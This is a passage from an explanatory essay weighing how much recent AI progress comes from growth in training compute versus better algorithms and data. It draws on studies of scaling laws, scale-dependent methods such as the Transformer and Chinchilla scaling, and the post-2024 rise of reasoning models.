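| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |
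| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% |

Scaling's share of progress is largest in a one-year comparison, from 2018 to 2019, when OpenAI greatly enlarged an existing design. Its share over nine years is smaller. If methods dominate over short periods and compute over long ones, we would expect the opposite. But spending rose sharply during this period, so we can't tell from these figures whether the difference is due to the length of the comparison or its date.

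### Combining many tests into one score

Companies seldom publish comparable losses now, and a single exam soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model m gets an ability C and each test b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

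where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point.

The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four of the tests. A computer adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions were as close as possible to the real scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared, because other models' scores link the tests. Chess websites rate puzzles similarly, based on which players solve them.

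The units are arbitrary, so the team set the difficulty of one common-sense test to zero and its slope to one. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the index in different units. In September 2026, its *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so researchers can compare the results with both. Ho, Denain and their colleagues first estimated how much compute raises ability when nothing else changes. They used three families of Llama models because Meta trained the different sizes in each family with the same recipe. On average, ability rose by 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

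They then subtracted compute's contribution from the scores of successive frontier models and found that the remainder grew by 0.297 a year. Without better methods, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to match one year of that growth. So the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

Frontier ability as a whole rose by 0.55 a year, which leaves a little under half for compute. Calculated separately, fivefold yearly growth in compute should add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 a year, which is also a little under half. Mertens and colleagues attributed a much larger share, 80 to 90%, to compute.

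But the estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families gave different results. Llama 2 implies a fourfold efficiency gain each year and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold gain, and the full range is from 1-fold to 50-fold. Better methods could have contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 of the 0.55 gained in ability each year, so compute's share could be between 10% and 80%.

The index also reduces every model to one number, although Claude models, for example, do better at coding and worse at images than their overall ability predicts. All the frontier gains after October 2024 came from reasoning models, so this method may count some of the compute spent on reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress.

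### Developers choose their compute

Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises a more basic objection to such regressions. A developer learns from small experiments how good its methods are before it decides how much to spend on the full run. Compute is therefore not independent of the methods' unobserved quality, and Whitfill shows that this can bias the result in either direction.

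If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, a regression attributes some of the gains from those methods to scale and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if developers use better methods instead of scale. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI with only a modest amount of data. If Anthropic cares only about being ahead, it has no reason to use more, and a regression would then underestimate how useful data is.

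Whitfill's evidence points toward the second case. In controlled experiments, where the method stays the same, the exponent for data is about 0.37. The 2024 regression by Ho, Besiroglu and their colleagues gave about 0.04. They calculated the rate of algorithmic progress by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If so, their halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years, and nearly all the progress would be due to compute.

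Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. Whitfill also ran simulations using that paper's dates and dataset sizes, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

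The same problem affects Mertens and colleagues' regression, though less severely. Their developer terms remove lasting differences between companies, but not changes within one. If OpenAI finds a better training method and then spends more on its next model because the method works, the regression can attribute part of the method's benefit to compute. Whitfill recommends running experiments or finding cases where something changed a developer's compute without changing its methods. A late delivery of chips might be one such case.

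### Estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year

Epoch AI's February 2026 survey found efficiency estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. Anson Ho, who wrote the survey and led both studies described above, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own 2024 paper.

Some of the spread comes from tiny samples. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly five times less training compute. A fivefold gain repeated every month for a year would raise efficiency by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Epoch AI treats such results as outliers, but less obvious flukes can also distort a trend when there are only a handful of models near each level of ability.

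None of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, because developers publish too little about the compute it uses. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of threefold a year, without explaining it. This gap has become more serious as developers have moved effort into reinforcement learning. Better data could lower compute's share of progress if it revealed more efficient training methods, or raise it if it revealed large, undisclosed use of compute.

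Developers can also train models to do well on the tests. This makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is, because a small model trained on suitable practice questions can score as well as a larger, more widely capable one. Mertens and colleagues found possible signs of this in mathematics, where the efficiency of individual models varied 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Ho thinks such training should make people only slightly more skeptical, since models carry over some of what they learn to other work.

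His own best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He finds this hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later one would be about a million times more efficient. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the difference.

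### An experiment with old and new data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested that explanation by training models themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then combined recipes and texts from different years and trained the resulting models with up to 10^19 operations. Comparing losses would have been unfair because each model has an advantage on material like its own training text, so they used ten fairly easy tests instead.

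At 10^19 operations, better data helped as much as using 12 times more compute, and better models helped as much as using 3.7 times more. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest text collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that had learned which pages improve a model.

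The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since their sum explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is much slower than most estimates from published records. The experiment avoids Whitfill's problem because Patel and Han set the compute themselves. But they could use only public methods and data, and companies presumably have better ones.

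The main weakness, as they acknowledge, is that their experiments were small. Llama 2 70B took about 80,000 times more compute than their largest runs. A small model benefits greatly from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity. A large model may do better with as much text as possible, even if much of it is poor, because heavy filtering leaves so little that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. The 12-fold gain from data could therefore be smaller for frontier models.

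The 3.7-fold gain may also understate the value of better designs. Patel and Han argue that these designs mattered mostly because they made larger training runs possible, by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory. A comparison at a fixed, small amount of compute can't measure that benefit. In their view, the scaling that other researchers credit to compute depended on these designs.

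### What the estimates imply for compute's share

These studies measure different things, but each yearly efficiency gain can be compared with the same growth in compute. The table shows compute's share of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale, assuming that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Compute's share |
|---|---:|---:|
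| Patel and Han, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 72% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 62% |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only, 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold | 56% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, many tests | 6-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10-fold | 41% |

The central estimates put compute's share of progress between about 40 and 70%. Epoch AI's survey has estimates of the improvement in methods and data as low as 1.1-fold and as high as 300-fold, which would put compute's share at 94% and 22%. Most of the disagreement is about how fast methods and data improved, because researchers know the growth of compute much better.

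The table also shows why 80 to 90% is probably too high for the frontier as a whole. For compute's share to be 80% when compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency could improve by only about 1.5-fold a year. That is possible if Whitfill is right about the direction of the bias, but it is slower than even the rate Patel and Han found with public methods. On these numbers, the claim that compute accounts for most progress holds if "most" means a little more than half, and fails if Ho's best guess is right.

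### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who previously led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, thinks the field has given scale too much credit. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues against laws that single out models by their training compute, and points to small models that easily beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which had over 20 times as many parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters.

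She also showed that such cases had become common. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years, while more and more large models scored below the best small one. She attributed these gains to cleaner data, distillation, training on instructions and human preferences, and letting models reason step by step or use tools, most of which add little training compute.

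Hooker's examples compare parameter counts, though, rather than compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers now train smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run for many users. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the usual approximation, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama still outperformed Falcon, so Hooker is right that better data and methods mattered, but their advantage was much smaller than the model sizes suggest.

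Hooker's small models beat large ones that were older or poorly made. Mertens and colleagues found the same rapid progress among small models, but they also found that the highest scores still came from models that used enormous amounts of compute. Better methods can let a company match last year's leader with less compute, but it may still need more chips to take the lead.

Reasoning models complicate this reply. On Ho, Denain and their colleagues' scale, o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, scored 2.29 at its highest setting, while the very large GPT-4.5, released within about a month of it, scored 2.09. This fits Hooker's view that training compute alone is a poor guide to ability, but o3-mini also uses a lot of compute on each answer.

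In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argued more broadly that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not how well a model does on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some researchers find clear trends after simply rescaling the results, while others find abilities that appear suddenly or even get worse with size. Mertens and colleagues could not explain 47% of score differences, which also suggests that compute predicts individual models' performance poorly. But compute could still have a large average effect, just as better diets could make a population taller even though diet only partly predicts a person's height.

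Hooker expects one replacement for larger models to be more computation while a model is answering, so she objects more to ever larger training runs than to compute in general. She also has a financial interest in the outcome, because her company, Adaption Labs, aims to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining. Fortune (2026) described the company, which had raised $50 million, as a significant bet against the industry's reliance on scale.

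Hooker grants that scaling has brought persuasive gains and calls size "the most de-risked tool" for getting more. She adds that scaling suits companies that plan by the quarter, because it brings predictable gains within that cycle and proposing a larger model is less risky than proposing an untested technique. The researchers Sutton describes, by contrast, neglected compute because its benefits came too late for their projects.

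## Methods whose advantage grows with compute

Researchers estimating compute's share usually treat a better method as a fixed multiplier. If the method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss in a small run, they assume it will do the same in a run a million times larger. That is roughly true of many methods, but others are *scale-dependent*, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. Byrnes's example of the Transformer showed that nobody can cleanly divide the credit for such gains between the method and the compute.

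### Parallel and diverging curves

On a chart of reducible loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, a scaling law is a straight line sloping downward, and the scaling exponent is its steepness. A method that saves the same factor of compute at every scale moves the whole line to the left, so the old and new lines are parallel and one number describes the gap between them. A scale-dependent method changes the slope. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows.

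Suppose the old method has exponent a and the new one has exponent b. To match the new method's result at compute C, the old method needs f(C) times as much, where

f(C) = k × C^(b/a − 1)

and k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with C.

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress assume that new methods raise ability by the same amount whatever the compute budget. Ho and colleagues made this assumption when they combined 38 tests to measure that progress, and they left the case where the gain varies with compute to future work.

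This matters for dividing the credit, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at their easier target and 29-fold at their harder one. On their fitted curve, the Transformer needed about 27 times as much compute to reach the harder target as the easier one. If a laboratory started with an LSTM, then switched to a Transformer and used 27 times as much compute, matching the result with the LSTM would have taken 27 × 29, or 783, times the original compute.

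If the laboratory switches designs first, the Transformer accounts for a factor of 7.9 and compute for a factor of 99. If it adds compute first, compute accounts for a factor of 27 and the Transformer for a factor of 29. On a log scale, compute's share of the same total improvement is 69% in the first order and 49% in the second. Averaging the two, which is how Shapley values are calculated, gives 59%.

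### Old and new designs at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and their colleagues had inferred from published models. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components made little difference. The modern way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain over the 2017 way, and a better optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The common schedules for changing the training step size differed by less than 5%.

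The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The separate measurements implied that reverting four components together would lose a factor of 3.55, but the actual loss was only a factor of 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. Reverting one component at a time therefore exaggerates how much each improvement contributed.

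Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM, produced a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, raised the total to about 76-fold. That is still short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 290.

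To see whether larger runs could explain the difference, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. These values give a power of 0.39 in the formula above, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's.

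The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which required no new design. Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Hoffmann's rule, which DeepMind's Chinchilla model demonstrated, is to enlarge the model and the text equally. Assuming that Hoffmann's formula is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching to his rule gives compute savings of only 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7-fold at 10^23. They caution that it is unclear how many developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

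The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute budget they used for 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule gave a 352-fold gain, the change to Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in log terms.

The Transformer was already much better than the LSTM in small runs, so the 88% is not compute's share of algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a more useful comparison, based on the paper's first version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 operations. That is about half the gain on a log scale, so efficiency would have doubled about every 13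 months instead of about every 7.

This makes a large difference to compute's estimated share of progress. Compute accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023, according to figures from Ho, Besiroglu and their colleagues. If half of the algorithmic gain also needed larger runs, and we credit that half to compute, its share rises to about 79%. The periods do not match exactly, so this range is rough.

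The result also depends on how much compute is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they expect from ten years of Moore's law. A researcher with a small, fixed budget could therefore have seen chips improve faster than algorithms, while a large company saw the reverse.

### Five powers of ten beyond the data

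These totals come from very small models. The largest Transformer run took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations by the usual approximation, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation over almost five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's curve has to extend even further, because an LSTM would need more than a thousand times as much compute to match a 2023 Transformer. Epoch AI calls such extrapolation "heroic" and notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

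Small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the total over that distance. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 operations to its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The central estimate has also fallen by about half from the 6,930-fold that Gundlach and colleagues gave for the same period in their conference abstract.

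The share due to scale-dependent methods has been steadier. It was close to 90% in the conference version, and MIT FutureTech, the group behind the work, reported 91% for the first version at the larger compute budgets of 2025. But these percentages cover only the gains the team could explain. The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the team left out gains from better data because the estimates were too uncertain. If the missing gains came from improvements that help equally at every scale, the scale-dependent share would fall from 88% to 72%.

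The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. The team searched for the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) at 11 sizes of each design, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study. Those settings can matter a great deal. Turning off dropout, a safeguard against memorizing the training text, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, a gain as large as the Transformer's whole advantage at the easier target. The team did turn dropout off and also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse, but it acknowledges that a full search at every scale might still improve the LSTM's scaling.

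A redesigned LSTM can scale very well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared one with Transformers similar to Llama 2, using 672 training runs and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The new design had a lower loss for the same compute, across a range of almost five powers of ten. The compute a Transformer needs to compare tokens grows with the square of the text's length, while the equivalent compute in the redesigned LSTM grows only in proportion to the length, which leaves more for the rest of the network. The team includes the design's developers, so an outside replication would be useful. The result is weak evidence about LSTMs as they were in 2012, but it suggests that the difference in slope comes from two particular recipes rather than from two families of design.

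Earlier research gives conflicting evidence on whether methods can change the slope. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that better designs and optimizers lowered the error but did not change the exponent. But it measured error against the number of training examples, and a method could leave that exponent unchanged while scaling better with compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech study by Droppo and Elibol (2021) that found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs.

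*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found a similar contrast with a larger model of about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold, while published estimates for the Transformer at large scale were 10- to 50-fold. But Josephson's team tested only one model size and relied on the literature to decide which methods depended on scale.

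There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute over the range researchers have tested, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the total gain at the frontier. Scale dependence also can't explain all recent progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

### The same models, two rates of progress

Scale-dependent methods also make the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose methods stay the same while their compute grows at the historical rate of about fourfold a year. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because their advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Measured against a *dense* Transformer, which uses all its parameters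 for every token, their efficiency does not rise, because they are twice as efficient at both the start and the end.

Both rates are correct for the same models, but a forecaster who took the 63% as the pace of invention would mispredict what happens if compute stops growing.

The 0% is probably too low, though, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, and found that the advantage grows with compute. They predicted an advantage of more than sevenfold at 10^22 operations. To check this, they trained a model that used only 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

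The fitted formula implies the advantage grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the imagined series' advantage over dense Transformers would grow by about 15% a year, and its advantage over LSTMs would also grow faster. The two rates would still be far apart. Counting the twofold gain as scale-dependent would raise the 88% share to about 97%, which would strengthen the paper's main conclusion.

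### What a small pilot can miss

The timing claim can hold even if the old method never plateaus, because a new method's advantage can grow with compute. Suppose a new method's compute-equivalent gain is only 1.1-fold in a pilot experiment, but its slope is steeper than the current method's by as much as the Transformer's was than the LSTM's. If both slopes stay constant, the gain grows as follows:

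| Growth in compute | In the pilot | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fivefold a year | 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 25 |
| Cheaper chips alone, 1.49-fold a year | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A 1.1-fold gain is easy to dismiss, since tuning the old method could probably achieve as much. At a company whose runs grow fivefold a year, the new method would be 25 times as efficient as the old one after five years. A group with a fixed budget, which relied on cheaper chips for more compute, would see a useful but not dramatic gain. If the new method needed twice as much compute as the old one in the pilot, it would catch up in 1.1 years at the company and 4.5 years at the group.

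The move to Chinchilla scaling fits this pattern, since a comparison at 10^20 operations would have shown almost no benefit. Josephson gives another example, multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so it seemed to offer little. Later, developers used it in large models such as Google's PaLM.

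The Transformer is a weaker example, although it accounts for most of the scale-dependent gain. It was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that its advantage was 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. The timing claim is right that a fair pilot would have badly underestimated the Transformer's eventual value, but wrong that the gain was hard to see, because the pilot would have clearly shown that it was better.

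Small experiments can also make a method look too good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering out poor text may be another case. A study mentioned by Forethought found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Researchers therefore can't assume that small experiments underrate every new method. They have to test each one at several scales to estimate how its advantage changes with scale, which takes more compute than a single pilot.

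### Davidson's case for frequent measurement

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence probably distorts AI companies' own measurements very little. He asks how fast methods would improve if AI systems did the research while computing power stayed nearly fixed. Past progress would be a misleading guide to this if it depended on growing compute. But he thinks companies compare each new model with a recent one, rather than with an LSTM, so compute has little time to grow between measurements.

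He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It estimates from its 2025 scaling curve that the older methods would need 10^26 operations to match the new model. The measured efficiency gain is therefore

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) = 3.3.

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would also train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. Suppose the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model. The gain at constant compute is then

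(2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5.

The company would overstate its progress only slightly in this example, but the numbers are invented to show the calculation, so they don't establish how large the error would be in practice. As a rough check, if the slope for the 2026 methods exceeded the slope for the 2025 methods by as much as the Transformer's exceeded the LSTM's, tripling compute would multiply the measured gain by 1.5. A true gain of 2.5 would then look like 3.8, a larger error than in the example. But few changes in a single year are likely to matter as much as the Transformer did, and the error is smaller when measurements are closer together. If compute grows fivefold a year, the same difference in slope inflates a three-month comparison by only 17%.

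Davidson's argument is therefore plausible for companies that measure this way, though he is guessing that they do. He asks them to publish the comparison at constant compute, which would settle the matter.

However, frequent measurement does not remove the problem for the timing claim. If a company adopts a promising method in March, its March measurement includes only the method's advantage at that scale. By June the method is part of the baseline, so any further growth in its advantage looks like a return on compute. This is the right treatment for estimating how methods would improve without more compute. But someone choosing which method to develop would miss most of its value, because the later gains are never credited to it.

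### Compute spent on finding methods

Compute also contributes to algorithmic progress through researchers' experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. For the Transformer, the total was only about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight chips.

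About half of the innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a full model. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

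But Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the papers also did not test their innovations at large scale, which may be the most important step for scale-dependent methods. The totals are therefore a lower limit on the compute researchers used, though Barnett notes that researchers short of compute could probably have managed with less.

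The experiments are also getting larger. Among innovations that needed significant compute, total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.9 to 3.4. Barnett estimates that computation per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth came from bigger budgets. Frontier training runs have grown faster, at about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap between a typical published experiment and a frontier run would double every year and widen about 30-fold in five years. Published experiments would become steadily worse guides to what works at the frontier.

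Companies can run much larger tests, and they spend heavily on them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Epoch AI can't say how much of the rest went to experiments.

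These are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of operations because chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix mistakes. The OpenAI figure also relies partly on projections that the company showed investors in September 2024. Its compute budget has grown severalfold since then, so the split may have changed. But the total was ten times the cost of the final runs, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere would hold even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

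Davidson has argued that researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Tests of that size may show how a method's results are trending without a full training run. Barnett's evidence and Josephson's reply are compatible if researchers can often find an idea with little compute but need far more to learn whether it will keep working at scale.

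More compute may also make good methods easier to recognize. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. At today's scale, a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so its inventor would need much less skill to notice that it worked.

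## Progress from reinforcement learning while pretraining stood still

If growth in compute explains most AI progress, a company whose training runs stop growing should soon slow down. OpenAI came close to testing this between 2023 and 2025. Its own loss figures show that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, its models rose from 126 to 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. By comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only 7 points apart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

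### Training compute after GPT-4

OpenAI trained each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. But GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining to stay on trend, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4.

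Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, but the largest models were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly outperform its leading rivals.

This seems to have continued at Anthropic into 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each, and often far less. That is at most about ten times GPT-4's compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth over the roughly three years since GPT-4 would have meant 125 times.

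The earlier estimates that compute accounts for 41 to 72% of progress assumed that training compute grew fivefold a year. If it grew only threefold in two and a half years, its share falls to 41% using Patel and Han's rate of improvement in methods and data, 20% using the sixfold annual rate from Ho, Denain and their colleagues, and 16% using Epoch AI's best guess. So growth in training compute does not explain most of the progress in the leading models of this period.

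These shares cover only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

OpenAI may not have planned the pause in pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, treats it as common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years before early 2026. But making models larger still improved them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the usual return on compute from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as that trend predicts.

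The trouble with GPT-4.5 was that other companies were getting similar results more cheaply. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

### How developers train reasoning models

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained model. Its developer then gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as contest mathematics with numerical answers or code that has to pass tests. The model writes out many attempts, step by step, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds of steps that led to right answers, without anyone having to write those steps. Over many problems, the model learns to split a task into parts, check its results and give up on an approach that isn't working. Developers usually combine reinforcement learning with training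 on written examples, in several stages, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes.

Writing out all this working takes more tokens, and a model has to run its whole network again for each one, so an answer with 30 times as many tokens needs roughly 30 times as much computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from Claude 3.6 Sonnet, wrote answers about 30 times as long as its predecessor's, according to Ord in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). With answers of equal length, the reasoning model was only a little better, so most of its advantage came from writing longer ones.

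Reinforcement learning used very little compute at first. Until September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Epoch AI illustrates the change with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training gives the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining, which cuts the total training cost by about 90%.

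OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, and good training problems take time to design. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

### A steeper trend from September 2024

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models that don't reason.

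The date of the change is less certain than its size. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% speedup starting in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Either reasoning models were not the whole cause, or the scores are too noisy to date a change to within a few months.

Epoch AI also compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, testing how well each curve predicted later results. On ECI, time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

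The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speedup. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike in the tasks recent reinforcement learning has focused on. The results also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest change would have been hard to detect.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

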